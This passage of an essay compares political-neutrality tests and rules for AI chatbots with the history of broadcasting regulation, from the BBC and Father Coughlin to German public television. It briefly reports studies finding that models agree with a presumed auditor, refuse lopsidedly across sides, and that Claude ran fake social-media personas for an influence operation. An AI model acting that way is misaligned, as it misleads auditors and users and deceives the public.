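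Anthropic's method is closer to the equal opportunities rule. It gives a model pairs of requests that differ only in their political side, such as the best case for and against a tax cut, and another model compares the two answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the evaluation also covers how well a chatbot engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic wanted its model to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis", and that it published the test while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

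Independent researchers have since used the same approach on a larger scale. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had a model grade 12,318 pairs of passages by 11 models in 16 languages, and it rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven. Gender, immigration and climate change were the worst topics, and all 11 models leaned the same way on them. But the share of pairs rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% across three graders, so a company could improve its score by switching graders.

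In a second test, Amayuelas and colleagues asked each model to write for a policy, against it and neutrally, and measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. The language of the request explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did, but they used only one translation of each prompt, so some of this could come from the wording. Of all the variation, 88% was between differently phrased requests on the same topic, in the same language and to the same model, so a single response is poor evidence of a model's politics.

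Another weakness of paired tests is that a model can pass by serving both sides badly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) asked four models to write left-leaning and right-leaning accounts of the same topics. Three produced clearly different versions at least 97% of the time, but GPT 5.5 did so only 45% of the time. A user who wanted the best case for a tax cut might get something close to the case against it.

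Refusals can also be lopsided. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, two Qwen models rejected the premise of a question for only one of the two countries in 22% and 14% of pairs. No other model did so in more than 2.8% of pairs.

Another approach is to ask the public. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines a neutral answer as one that people on both sides approve of, and collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 participants. Liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok, though the lean varied by issue. Similarly, in a study that Harrison (2025) describes for Stanford's business school, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in popular models, and more users trusted models that had been instructed to be neutral. Measuring approval avoids relying on a machine as judge, but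 people may disapprove of an accurate answer they dislike.

A model's political answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), a study of six models, argues that some of what audits record as political bias is a tendency to agree with the presumed questioner. A model might then lean one way for an academic auditor and another for its ordinary users.

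None of these tests measures whether a chatbot's answers move opinion equally in both directions. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls's argument that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect cannot all be achieved at once, and that neutrality of effect is impossible. If the arguments for a tax cut are more persuasive than those against it, two equally careful answers, one for each side, will still produce more supporters than opponents. A regulator who tried to correct this would have to make one side's case worse.

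### Neutrality as a condition of government contracts

President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on 23 July 2025. The executive order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". One is truth-seeking, which includes admitting uncertainty. The other is ideological neutrality, which means models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma, and no example from the right.

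The order allows a model to argue a position. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A model may therefore make the best case for a tax cut when a user asks for it, but a hidden instruction to favour tax cuts would break the rule. The distinction is sensible and would also help users outside government.

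In December the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) set out how agencies should apply the order. They must ask vendors for the model's rules of use, a technical summary, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They can also ask for the standing instructions that shape a model's replies and the results of bias tests, including tests with paired prompts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in May.

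Writing the principles into a contract proved harder. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, published a draft in March 2026 that asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June draft dropped that qualifier and required contractors to ensure compliance. It also removed the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. In August, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations objected that the draft did not define "objectivity" or "historical accuracy", yet let the government use its own tests to decide whether a model met those standards. A company whose model failed could lose the contract and have to pay to remove its system.

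GSA then removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most mentions of the principles from the final version, according to Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models put accuracy and objectivity first when users want facts or analysis. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

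The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not define, and can suspend its use at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that this wording could be code for refusing to work with companies over content that officials deem ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter version left less room for political abuse, but did not eliminate it.

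These powers are weaker than the FCC's power over a radio station. A company that loses a federal contract can still serve everyone else, and a government has good reason to care about the accuracy of what it buys. But a company might find it cheaper to adjust one model for all its customers than to maintain a separate one for the government, and the public would get a chatbot adjusted to please officials. GSA could reduce that risk by publishing its test questions and results, and by testing with paired requests instead of searching for "ideological content". A contractor could then repeat the test and dispute the result, and officials would have to hold answers that favour the president to the same standard as answers that criticise him.

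## Exclusion: keeping extremists off the air

Rules on balance are based on the idea that each side of an argument deserves a hearing. Many interwar officials and broadcasters did not think that fascists, Communists or antisemites deserved one, and kept them off the air. In Germany the government decided whom to exclude. In Britain the decision was formally the BBC's, and in the United States station owners agreed on a common code.

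### German bans on the air and in print

Weimar governments kept the Nazis and Communists almost entirely off the radio, but had much less control over newspapers. A 1922 law let them restrict the press in exceptional circumstances, and in 1931, as street violence grew, emergency decrees allowed them to ban whole editions for seditious content. Between 1930 and 1932 the authorities issued 284 bans, including 99 against Nazi papers and 77 against *Rote Fahne*, the main Communist daily.

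The newspaper bans had no measurable effect on readership. Germany had thousands of newspapers, so readers could buy another with the same outlook until their own returned. The authorities banned *Rote Fahne* 77 times, so it must have resumed publication dozens of times.

A milder measure also failed. In December 1929 the Prussian interior ministry stopped sending official announcements to three newspapers owned by Alfred Hugenberg, a nationalist press baron. Carl Severing, the Social Democratic interior minister, expected their readers to switch to other papers, but the finance ministry thought it unlikely that anyone would switch to get official news. Hugenberg's papers went to court, and began receiving the announcements again in 1932.

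Exclusion from radio probably achieved more, because listeners had few other stations to turn to, though the government's own broadcasts were part of the reason radio reduced the Nazi vote in 1930. The exclusion ended when Hitler became chancellor.

### Whom the BBC turned away

In 1935 the BBC planned a series of political talks that would include Harry Pollitt, a leading Communist, and Sir Oswald Mosley, the head of the British Union of Fascists. According to the BBC's *The Citizen and His Government*, the Foreign Office objected first to Pollitt, who had recently spoken at a Communist gathering in Moscow. Three weeks later, after Italy had invaded Abyssinia, it objected to Mosley as well.

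The BBC's governors replied that the government could use its own legal powers to stop the talks, expecting that ministers would not dare. After that autumn's general election, the governors offered to cancel the talks, but only if the BBC could give the government's anxiety as the reason. Lord Stanhope, a Foreign Office minister, in effect dared them to go ahead, knowing that the BBC's charter was coming up for renewal. The governors gave in. When the prime minister told the Cabinet that the BBC had withdrawn the talks, the minutes recorded congratulations.

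Officially, the BBC had used its own discretion, and ministers had got what they wanted without giving an order that Parliament or the public could challenge.

The BBC let the main parties choose political speakers, which made it hard for Winston Churchill to get on the air, though he was no extremist. In December 1929 he offered £100 of his own money to speak for half an hour. John Reith, the BBC's director general, refused because he did not want to start selling airtime. In 1931 the BBC would not let Churchill discuss self-government for India while Parliament was debating it. Churchill blamed Reith, but the broadcasting historian Sterling (2005) attributes the refusal to the BBC's habit of going along with reasonable requests from the government of the day. The Spectator (1933) supported the BBC on India. Churchill finally gave his talk on India in January 1935.

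Churchill spoke on the BBC ten times between 1930 and 1939, according to the International Churchill Society (2012), though two of those broadcasts were charity appeals. In a 1934 talk he warned about German rearmament. As prime minister in 1952, he complained that the BBC had kept him off the air for eleven years, but it had limited his airtime without silencing him. The evidence that it suppressed his views is much stronger for India than for rearmament. He could also speak in Parliament, write for newspapers and broadcast in America, where the networks paid him well. A less famous person who disagreed with every party leader would have had far fewer alternatives.

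The BBC used a different test in wartime. In March 1941 it announced that it would not invite anyone to broadcast who had taken part in "public agitation against the national war effort", but that it did not otherwise exclude people for their politics (BBC, 1941). The ban covered performers as well as speakers, so a musician could lose work over a speech made elsewhere.

### How Father Coughlin lost his stations

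No single authority in American broadcasting could shut out Father Coughlin. The three big networks refused to deal with him, according to Time's *Jewel Preserved*, but independent stations still sold him airtime. When the New York station WOR stopped accepting paid religious programmes in 1938, he moved to WMCA, another station there.

On 20 November 1938, less than two weeks after the Kristallnacht attacks on Germany's Jews, Coughlin told his listeners that Nazi persecution was a reaction to communism, for which he largely blamed Jews. He also claimed that Jewish bankers in New York had helped pay for the Russian Revolution. According to *Radio Priest*, Warren's biography of Coughlin, the owner of the station WMCA, Donald Flamm, had seen the script and demanded changes, but got only slight ones. He let the talk go out and had an announcer tell listeners afterwards that Coughlin had "uttered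 many misstatements of fact". Flamm then asked to see future scripts 48 hours ahead, and refused to carry the next broadcast.

On 18 December several thousand people surrounded WMCA's studios, some of them shouting "Heil Hitler". The pickets returned on later Sundays and also targeted Jewish-owned shops. A Berlin newspaper ran the headline "America is Not Allowed to Hear the Truth". By refusing one programme, WMCA gave Coughlin's supporters a grievance to organise around, and he kept most of his audience. In September 1939 he was still on more than 40 stations, at an estimated cost of $6,600 a week, according to *Ban on Coughlin Under Code Indicated*, a report in the trade magazine *Broadcasting*.

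By then the stations had agreed on a rule that would exclude him. In July 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade body, adopted a code under which its members would no longer sell time for the discussion of controversial issues. They would give the time away, dividing it fairly between the sides. Candidates, and people campaigning over a ballot measure, could still buy time. The National Association of Broadcasters (1939) gave three reasons:

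- Stations had a duty to air public debate whether or not anyone would pay for it.
- A station that sold time to one side would have to sell it to everybody, and would lose control of the balance of its programmes.
- If time were for sale, the people with the most money would end up with almost all of it. The association considered this by far the most important reason.

A separate clause said that nobody could use radio to attack another person's race or religion.

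The code took effect on 1 October 1939. Europe had been at war for a month, and Coughlin was urging his listeners to oppose American arms sales to the countries fighting Hitler. The association's code committee quickly decided that his programme was controversial and that stations could not sell him time. At least four stations dropped him, according to Broadcasting (1939), but in Worcester, Massachusetts, a rival station began carrying him after the first dropped him. Other stations had already renewed their contracts, which the code allowed them to honour. Warren reports that Coughlin assembled 48 stations for the 1939–40 season, slightly more than before.

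He lost his network when those contracts ran out. In 1940 most of the large stations turned him down. Many small ones accepted, but he gave up the series and said that powerful men in radio had forced him to.

### The code, the regulator, the Church and the war

The association credited its own code. In the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *N A B Hails Barring of Coughlin by Radio Stations*, it called the outcome "a real milestone in self regulation" and said its headquarters had put almost no pressure on stations. The timing supports its claim about the code. Most stations had kept Coughlin for a year and a half after the November broadcast, and dropped him once they had a general rule to point to and no contract to break. But the association represented only a little over half of the country's stations, and its harshest penalty was expulsion, so something else may explain why owners were so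 willing to comply.

Station owners may have feared for their licences. FCC officials said they had nothing to do with drafting or enforcing the code. But according to Broadcasting's *First Code Act Brings NAB Discord* (1939), a lawyer for one of the owners who carried Coughlin warned at the committee's October meeting that if the association publicly cited a station for defying the code, competitors might apply for its frequency. Broadcasting's *McDonald Urges FCC To Leave Television in Private Industry Hands* (1939) quotes two Washington columnists who wrote in November that the FCC's chairman, James Fly, would consider making the code's rules binding if the industry failed to enforce them.

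*FCC to Probe Bar on Anti-Coughlin Speech* (Heinl Radio Business Letter, 1939) reports that the FCC was also going to investigate a complaint that WJR, Coughlin's home station in Detroit, had refused to broadcast an answer to him. A station that sold Coughlin an hour might therefore have had to give his opponents an hour. All this made his money less attractive to stations, but none of it was an order to drop him, and no owner is on record as having dropped him out of fear.

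As a priest, Coughlin needed permission to broadcast from Edward Mooney, the archbishop of Detroit, which gave Mooney a power that neither the stations nor the FCC had. Mooney used it cautiously, for fear of making Coughlin a martyr. One Sunday early in 1940, listeners who tuned in for the sermon heard organ music because Mooney's censors had rejected the whole script as antisemitic. Coughlin evaded the censors on other occasions, once by sending them a script the day after he had broadcast it. The Church disrupted the programme but didn't end it. Mooney would probably have made a comeback difficult, since he told the Vatican that he was ready to reprimand Coughlin publicly for any return to election campaigning.

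Wartime law came too late to affect Coughlin's broadcasts, but it ended his newspaper, *Social Justice*, which kept printing antisemitic and pro-German articles after the United States entered the war. In April 1942 the Post Office stopped carrying the paper under the Espionage Act of 1917, and a grand jury began hearing witnesses on whether it was seditious. President Roosevelt's officials preferred not to put a priest on trial. On 1 May Coughlin signed an agreement with Mooney under which he would lose his right to act as a priest if he took part in any publication without permission. Three days later the publisher gave up the paper's mailing privilege, and the government dropped the case.

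The 1942 settlement was the most complete exclusion and the least open. No court tried Coughlin or decided whether his paper had broken the law. The New York Times called the paper's contents filthy but questioned whether the government should suppress it without charging anyone with sedition.

### Objections to the code

John Patt, a Cleveland station manager and vice-president of WJR, telegraphed the code committee that its rule was "the first shackle on freedom of speech on the radio". He predicted that well-known commentators on sponsored programmes would have to stop giving opinions. He thought stations should sell time to controversial speakers and offer their opponents the same terms. Patt's employers were making money from Coughlin, but his argument does not depend on that.

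Lawyers for the American Civil Liberties Union defended the code. They answered that it had only taken the profit out of free speech and had put people without money on the same footing as people with it. They also thought it improper for a station to complain about censorship when it had refused to air replies to Coughlin.

The New York Daily News dismissed the promise of free time as "flossy chatter", predicting that stations would give away only the hours they could not sell. This proved fairly accurate. By 1946, according to the American Historical Association, trade unions and consumer cooperatives could not buy time to present their views and had to rely on whatever free time was available. Businesses, meanwhile, bought entertainment programmes and faced accusations of using them to argue their side of industrial disputes. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Broadcasting of Controversial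 Issues* adds that refusing to sell time for controversy kept stations from offending audiences and advertisers.

The code also restricted some of Coughlin's opponents. Walton Cole, a Unitarian minister in Toledo, had been buying airtime to answer him and now had to avoid controversy. Cole accepted this and said he had never wanted Coughlin silenced, only heard alongside other speakers. The committee also turned away supporters of the Townsend Plan for old-age pensions, except in California, where a pension scheme was on the ballot.

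A rule aimed openly at antisemites would have spared Cole and the pensioners, but a committee of station owners would have had to judge each speaker's opinions. The broadcasters avoided most of these judgments by banning a whole category of paid speech, which also excluded many people who had done nothing wrong.

### Rules on the political use of AI models

AI companies face a similar choice. OpenAI's usage policies, published in October 2025, ban political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Anthropic had an equally broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the rule to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. It said the old rule had hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Google's generative AI policy prohibits misleading claims about democratic processes, but not campaigning itself.

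OpenAI's rule resembles the broadcasters' code. Nobody at the company has to decide which candidates are extremists. But an honest candidate for a town council loses a cheap assistant, while a rich opponent can still hire writers. Anthropic's rule should exclude fewer honest users, but it requires staff to judge what counts as deceptive.

Both companies use automated systems to detect violations, have staff investigate suspicious accounts, and can suspend the people behind them. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democrat running against President Biden in the primaries. Phillips's supporters had commissioned the chatbot, and it told users that it was an AI. Enforcement has been inconsistent. In August 2023 the Washington Post found that ChatGPT would readily write messages tailored to particular groups of voters, which OpenAI's rules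 then prohibited. Several firms sold campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms, so company rules did not keep conversational AI out of electioneering.

The companies have a stronger case for removing influence operations, which are covert campaigns that use fake accounts or hide who is behind them. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. It said that none seemed to have gained a much larger audience by using its models. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on social media and to decide when each should comment on, like or share real users' posts. Investigators can identify such an operation by its false identities, without judging its opinions. The BBC could not have used that ground to keep Churchill or Pollitt off the air, since their identities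 were well known.

These removals are hard to evaluate because a company can count only the operations it finds. An operator who loses one account can move to another provider or an open-weight model, as Coughlin moved from one Worcester station to the other. Social media platforms and phone networks can still block the campaign, and AI companies can help by sharing which accounts they have traced.

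A user whom OpenAI or Anthropic suspends can appeal, but the same company decides the appeal. The 1939 code had a similar weakness. A station could appeal from the code committee to the association's board, but a speaker the station had dropped could not. Likewise, when a campaign rents its chatbot from a supplier, the supplier holds the account, so the candidate may have no right to appeal. An election authority independent of ministers could hear appeals from candidates and parties quickly enough to matter before polling day.

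It would also help to know when a government had asked for the exclusion. Officials who want a critic cut off from an AI service can ask in private and let the company take the blame, much as the Foreign Office did with the BBC. The BBC's governors responded well in 1935 by offering to cancel the talks only if they could say why. A law could require AI companies to publish any official request to exclude a political user, but it would not cover a company that guessed what officials wanted and acted before they asked.

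## Public broadcasters and their independence from government

The BBC's governors cancelled the political talks of 1935 without an order from any minister. They knew that the government would soon decide whether to renew the BBC's charter, and on what terms. So a public broadcaster can be free on paper and still do what ministers want. Four questions help to establish how free it really is:

- **Appointment:** who chooses the people in charge, and who can dismiss them?
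- **Money:** who sets the broadcaster's income, and can they cut it at short notice?
- **Content:** who can order the broadcaster to carry something or leave it out?
- **Emergency:** what can the government do in a crisis, and who decides that there is one?

A good answer to three of these may not be enough, because a government needs only one way to apply pressure.

### How Britain designed the BBC

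In 1923 a committee under Sir Frederick Sykes examined British broadcasting for the government. It wanted public control of radio, but did not want a government department to run the stations. According to Coase's *British Broadcasting* (1950), the committee reasoned that ministers would have to defend to Parliament the items in government concerts. A government that chose the news and talks would also face constant suspicion of helping its own party, and if it tried to avoid controversy, the service would become "intolerably dull".

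The committee thought it unfair to charge every taxpayer for a service that only radio owners could use. It rejected advertising as the main source of income, partly because only big firms would be able to buy the limited airtime. That left the annual licence fee on receivers, which would bring the broadcaster more money if it attracted more listeners.

A second committee, under the Earl of Crawford, reported in March 1926. By then John Reith, who ran the British Broadcasting Company, had persuaded most interested people that Britain should have a single broadcaster, which he considered essential to maintaining standards. Crawford's committee proposed a public corporation. Its governors would be "persons of judgment and independence" who did not represent any interest group, and they would have as much freedom as Parliament was willing to grant.

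The government created the BBC by royal charter for ten years from 1 January 1927. It used a charter rather than a special Act because, the Postmaster General explained, an Act might make the public think of the BBC as "a creature of Parliament". But the terms still gave ministers a good deal of power. *Birth of Broadcasting* (Briggs, 1961) shows this in detail.

Ministers chose all five BBC governors for five-year terms. The first chairman, Lord Clarendon, was a junior minister when they picked him. When the new governors protested against the financial terms in October 1926, the Postmaster General hinted that he could find five replacements. Clarendon gave in, and the government then published the terms as "mutually agreed".

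The licence fee was ten shillings (half a pound). The Post Office first took 12.5% for its costs. The BBC received 90% of what remained from the first million licences, 80% from the second, 70% from the third and 60% from any beyond that. With three million licences, listeners would pay £1.5 million and the BBC would get £1.05 million. It would receive just over half the fee from each further licence, so the government's share grew as the BBC became more popular.

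The Postmaster General could order the BBC in writing not to broadcast any particular item or class of material, and he immediately used this power to ban controversy. Government departments could also make the BBC carry their announcements. He said this second power was for things like gale warnings and outbreaks of foot-and-mouth disease, and that the House of Commons would punish any government that went further. In an emergency, he could take over the stations.

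The power to forbid material remained in use. In October 1988 the home secretary used its successor to stop the BBC from broadcasting the voices of people speaking for Sinn Féin and other Northern Irish organisations. The ban lasted until 1994, and the BBC showed them speaking while actors read their words. Because the censorship was open, the public could at least see what the government had done and argue about it.

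### The General Strike

The hardest test of the BBC's independence came eight months before the Charter took effect. On 3 May 1926, British trade unions began a general strike in support of coal miners, who were in a wage dispute with their employers. Printers also walked out, so most national newspapers stopped appearing in their usual form, and millions of people depended on the radio for news. The BBC was still a private company, but the government could legally give it messages to broadcast or take it over.

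Winston Churchill, the chancellor of the exchequer, was editing the government's strike newspaper, the *British Gazette*, and wanted to use the BBC in the same way. He told a Cabinet committee on 6 May that it was "monstrous" not to make the best possible use of the BBC. According to History Workshop, he also objected to its neutrality, comparing the strike to a fire and the government to the fire brigade. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, preferred to leave the BBC some autonomy, but the Cabinet did not formally decide against a takeover until 11 May, the day before the strike ended. Until then, Reith had to assume that the government might take over the BBC if it objected to a broadcast.

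Reith argued that listeners would stop trusting a commandeered BBC, which would then be of no use to the government. But he was not neutral. He disliked the idea of a general strike and told his staff afterwards that the BBC had been "for the Government in the crisis". Some of the staff had worked in the Admiralty office of J. C. C. Davidson, who was in charge of government news and checked the BBC's daily editorial. Baldwin addressed the country from Reith's house, and Reith supplied the passage in which Baldwin called himself a man of peace.

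The bulletins were still very different from the *Gazette*. They carried statements by the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which the *Gazette* left out, and summarised articles from the unions' paper. Briggs found no fabrication in them. But the BBC told its local stations to broadcast nothing "calculated to extend the area of the strike". On 7 May it wrongly reported that railwaymen were going back to work at Oxford and that the strike had collapsed in Salisbury. The unions pointed out the mistakes, but the BBC did not correct them on the air.

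On 7 May the Archbishop of Canterbury asked to broadcast an appeal by church leaders. They wanted the unions to call off the strike, the government to renew its subsidy to the mines and the owners to withdraw their new wage scales, all at the same time. Baldwin had told the archbishop that he would rather the BBC did not carry the appeal but would not stop it. Davidson advised Reith to refuse, because the broadcast would give Churchill's group the excuse they wanted to take over the BBC. Reith refused and told the archbishop that he had made the decision himself. The BBC broadcast the appeal on 11 May, the day the Cabinet ruled out a takeover.

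The Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, asked to speak on the BBC on 10 May and offered to change his script however Reith wanted. The evening before, the BBC had carried a speech by the Liberal Lord Grey that bitterly criticised the unions. Reith recommended letting MacDonald reply, but the government opposed this. Reith complained in his diary that ministers would not admit to controlling the BBC and that they "make me take the onus of turning people down". The BBC did not broadcast a Labour speaker until two days after the strike ended.

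Reith later told his senior staff that a Labour speaker had been impossible because the High Court had declared the strike illegal. The dates do not support this, because the judge gave that opinion on 11 May, a day after the government opposed MacDonald's request. Lawyers later disputed the opinion. A prominent lawyer had argued in Parliament on 6 May that the strike was illegal, but that was not a court ruling.

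Historians and journalists still disagree about whether Reith saved the BBC's independence or gave it up. Crawley, a former BBC news editor, wrote in *Goodbye to SOGAT* (1980) that the independence Reith won had lasted. Tom Mills, a sociologist, argues in openDemocracy's *The General Strike to Corbyn* that the BBC dismally failed the test of its independence. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought its independence "was secure so long as it was not exercised". *Immovable object, irresistible force*, a study of Reith and Churchill, argues that Reith compromised deliberately because he believed that accepting limits on impartiality was the only reliable way to protect the BBC.

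The *Gazette* is the best evidence for Reith's defenders, since it is a fair guide to what Churchill would have done with the radio. Listeners also seemed satisfied. The BBC counted 3,696 appreciative letters and 176 critical ones, though strikers may have been less inclined to write. The BBC also sometimes turned down people the government liked. In 1925 it refused a speech on behalf of a body recruiting volunteers to keep supplies moving in a strike, unless a trade unionist could comment too. In August 1926 it refused Churchill's request to give airtime to a union leader who had opposed the strike.

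But the BBC was not at risk of a takeover at the time of either refusal. During the strike, Reith protected the accuracy of the news much better than he protected the range of speakers. Listeners could learn roughly how many people had stopped work, but could not hear a union leader explain why. Reith also took the blame for decisions that ministers had influenced, which spared the ministers from having to defend them. The governors did much the same in 1935, even though by then they had a charter meant to make them independent. Taylor's remark seems fair on this point.

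### Canada's second attempt

Canada's first public broadcaster, the Commission of 1932, was weaker than the BBC. According to Peers, listeners paid over $1.29 million in licence fees in the financial year 1932–33 and the Commission received $150,000, though it had only started work that winter. Graham (2014) recounts in *As Canadian as Possible* that the Cabinet threatened to halve the Commission's budget in 1933, while the prime minister was abroad, and gave way only when the chairman threatened to resign. Given this pressure, his gentle handling of the governing party over "Mr. Sage" is not surprising.

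Gladstone Murray, a Canadian at the BBC, knew how governments could influence a broadcaster because he had been the BBC's news editor at the Admiralty during the General Strike. In 1933 he advised the Canadian government on reform, telling it that broadcasting was too important to leave to private enterprise and "too sensitive to be brought fully into the machinery of state". He recommended letting the Commission choose its own staff, keeping the details of its spending out of parliamentary debate, and separating the licence fee from general revenue.

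The Act that created the CBC in 1936 adopted much of this. Nine part-time governors from different regions set policy, a general manager ran the service, and the CBC received the licence fee, minus the cost of collecting it. Murray became the first general manager. The Cabinet still set the fee and appointed the governors, for only three years at a time.

In 1942 the Canadian government held a national vote on whether to release it from its promise not to conscript men for service overseas. The CBC denied airtime to the main organisation campaigning for a No vote in Quebec. As in 1926, a public broadcaster shut out the government's opponents on the issue where they most needed a hearing. About seven in ten Quebec voters still chose No.

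Another weakness of Canada's design was that, until 1958, the CBC regulated the private stations it competed with. Private owners had objected to the same arrangement under the Commission. Even if the CBC treated them fairly, they had reason to doubt its motives. A public body that both offered an AI assistant and regulated private ones would have the same conflict of interest.

### German distance from the state

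After 1945 the Allied occupiers wanted to prevent any German government from controlling the country's radio again. *Comparative Media Regulation in the United States and Europe* explains that they divided broadcasting among the Länder, the German states. Each broadcaster had a supervisory board with members from political parties and groups such as trade unions and professional associations. The Germans wanted so many interests on the board that none could dominate it, whereas Crawford had wanted governors who represented nobody.

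Konrad Adenauer, the federal chancellor, tried to get around this in 1960 by founding a television company that the federal government controlled. Several states sued. On 28 February 1961 the Constitutional Court ruled that broadcasting was a matter for the states. It also ruled that the constitution's guarantee of free broadcasting forbade handing a broadcaster to the state or to any single social group. This second principle, known as distance from the state (*Staatsferne*), also binds the state governments.

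The states then founded the national television channel ZDF and gave politicians many of the seats on its supervisory bodies. In 2009 conservatives on its administrative council blocked a new contract for the chief editor, Nikolaus Brender, against the wishes of ZDF's director. Two state governments challenged the rules on ZDF's supervision in the Constitutional Court. On 25 March 2014 the court held that people from the state or close to it may fill no more than a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies and their committees. The limit covers ministers, members of parliament, senior officials and party representatives. The court also held that governments may not have a decisive say in choosing the other members.

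State-linked members may hold at most a third of the seats on ZDF's television council, and they now hold 20 of the 60. Electing a director takes 36 votes, so even if all 20 voted together, they would need the votes of 16 independent members. They seldom have reason to vote together, since they come from rival parties and different states.

The cap works less well if the other members have party loyalties of their own. *Comparative Media Regulation in the United States and Europe* cites the criticism that a board may consist largely of like-minded partisans, even when many formally represent civic groups. Andreas Paulus, one of the judges in 2014, thought the cap was too high and wanted to bar members of governments from the boards altogether.

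| | BBC, 1927 | CBC, 1936 | ZDF, after 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Ministers chose all five governors | Cabinet chose all nine governors | A council with at most a third of its members linked to the state elects the director |
| Money | Share of a licence fee, on terms set by ministers | Licence fee set by Cabinet | Household fee; experts recommend the amount and state parliaments approve it |
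| Content | The BBC, unless a minister forbade something | The CBC | ZDF, supervised by its council |
| Emergency | Ministers could take over the stations | Cabinet had wide wartime powers over communications | Governments get airtime for official announcements |

ZDF has the strongest formal protection, but its funding is still vulnerable. In 2020 the state of Saxony-Anhalt blocked a rise in the household fee that the experts had recommended and the other 15 states supported. The Constitutional Court put the rise into effect in 2021. The states then failed to enact the increase recommended for 2025, and the broadcasters went back to court. This kind of legal protection depends on the government not having chosen the judges for their loyalty.

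### Recent pressure on public broadcasters

In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to choose every member of the new Media Council for nine-year terms. These terms protected one party's nominees from the next government, whereas long terms normally protect officials from the government in power. The state also moved the public broadcasters' staff and property into a single fund, and the media authority appointed its head. In recordings from 2019, an editor told staff that the institution did not support the opposition. During the 2022 election campaign, public television gave the opposition's candidate for prime minister five minutes.

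In Poland, the Law and Justice party passed a law at the turn of 2016 that let a minister appoint and dismiss the heads of public television and radio. Their news soon became openly partisan. After a new coalition took office in December 2023, its culture minister dismissed the managers under company law, and the news channel went off the air for days. The president vetoed the broadcasters' funding, and the minister put the companies into liquidation to keep control of them. The new government had good reason to act, since millions of people were paying for party propaganda, but it relied on a minister's power as owner, which another government could use to reverse the change.

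**United States.** The Corporation for Public Broadcasting passed federal money to local stations, and the law forbade officials to control its programmes. Congress approved its funds two years ahead so that politicians could not punish a broadcast with an immediate cut. President Trump accused public broadcasters of bias and asked Congress to take back about $1.1 billion it had already approved, which it did in July 2025. The corporation began to close within weeks. Many stations survived on donations, but small rural stations had relied most on the corporation's money. Advance funding protects a broadcaster from delay and bargaining, but a willing majority can still repeal it.

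The BBC is less exposed to government influence than it was in 1927, but ministers still have some. They choose the chairman and four of the other 13 board members. One chairman, Richard Sharp, resigned in 2023 after an inquiry found that he had not properly disclosed his part in arranging a loan for Boris Johnson, the prime minister who had backed his appointment. Ministers also set the licence fee, and froze it for two years from 2022. The present Charter expires at the end of 2027, and the government's review of it has considered advertising and subscription as sources of income.

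The two most useful reforms would be to take the remaining appointments away from ministers and to stop the Charter from expiring regularly. The 1935 episode is a good argument for the second. Parliament would still need to examine the BBC from time to time, but the BBC would not have to worry about its survival while reporting on the people who decide whether it survives.

### Publicly funded AI

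Some governments already pay for language models. Switzerland's federal technology institutes in Zurich and Lausanne and its national supercomputing centre developed Apertus, which was released in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters. The developers published the parameters, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data, so outsiders can look for sources of political slant in how the model was trained, which they can't do with most commercial models. Spain's ALIA models come from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a consortium owned mostly by the national and Catalan governments.

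Others, including the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, want governments to go further and provide a "public option", a model that a public body would build and offer in competition with companies. It could resemble a government department or the BBC, depending on its design. The last row of the table shows a possible design that borrows the better safeguards from broadcasting.

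| | Appointment | Money | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | The Swiss government appoints the heads of both institutes | Mainly public research funds | The researchers, then whoever runs a copy | Nobody can recall published copies |
| ALIA | Governments hold most of the consortium | Mainly public funds | The researchers, then whoever runs a copy | Nobody can recall published copies |
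| Assistant run by a ministry | Ministers | Annual budget | Officials | Ministers could change its instructions in minutes |
| Assistant run by an independent corporation | A board with at most a third of its seats linked to the state | A fee or grant fixed for several years on expert advice | The board, which publishes the standing instructions | Written orders that the public can see and that soon expire |

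Judged as a broadcaster, Apertus does poorly on independence in appointments and funding, but it is a research project, and academic freedom gives its developers some protection. Publishing the model helps more. If a later government ordered a biased version, people could keep using the old one and compare the two, an option BBC listeners did not have in 1926.

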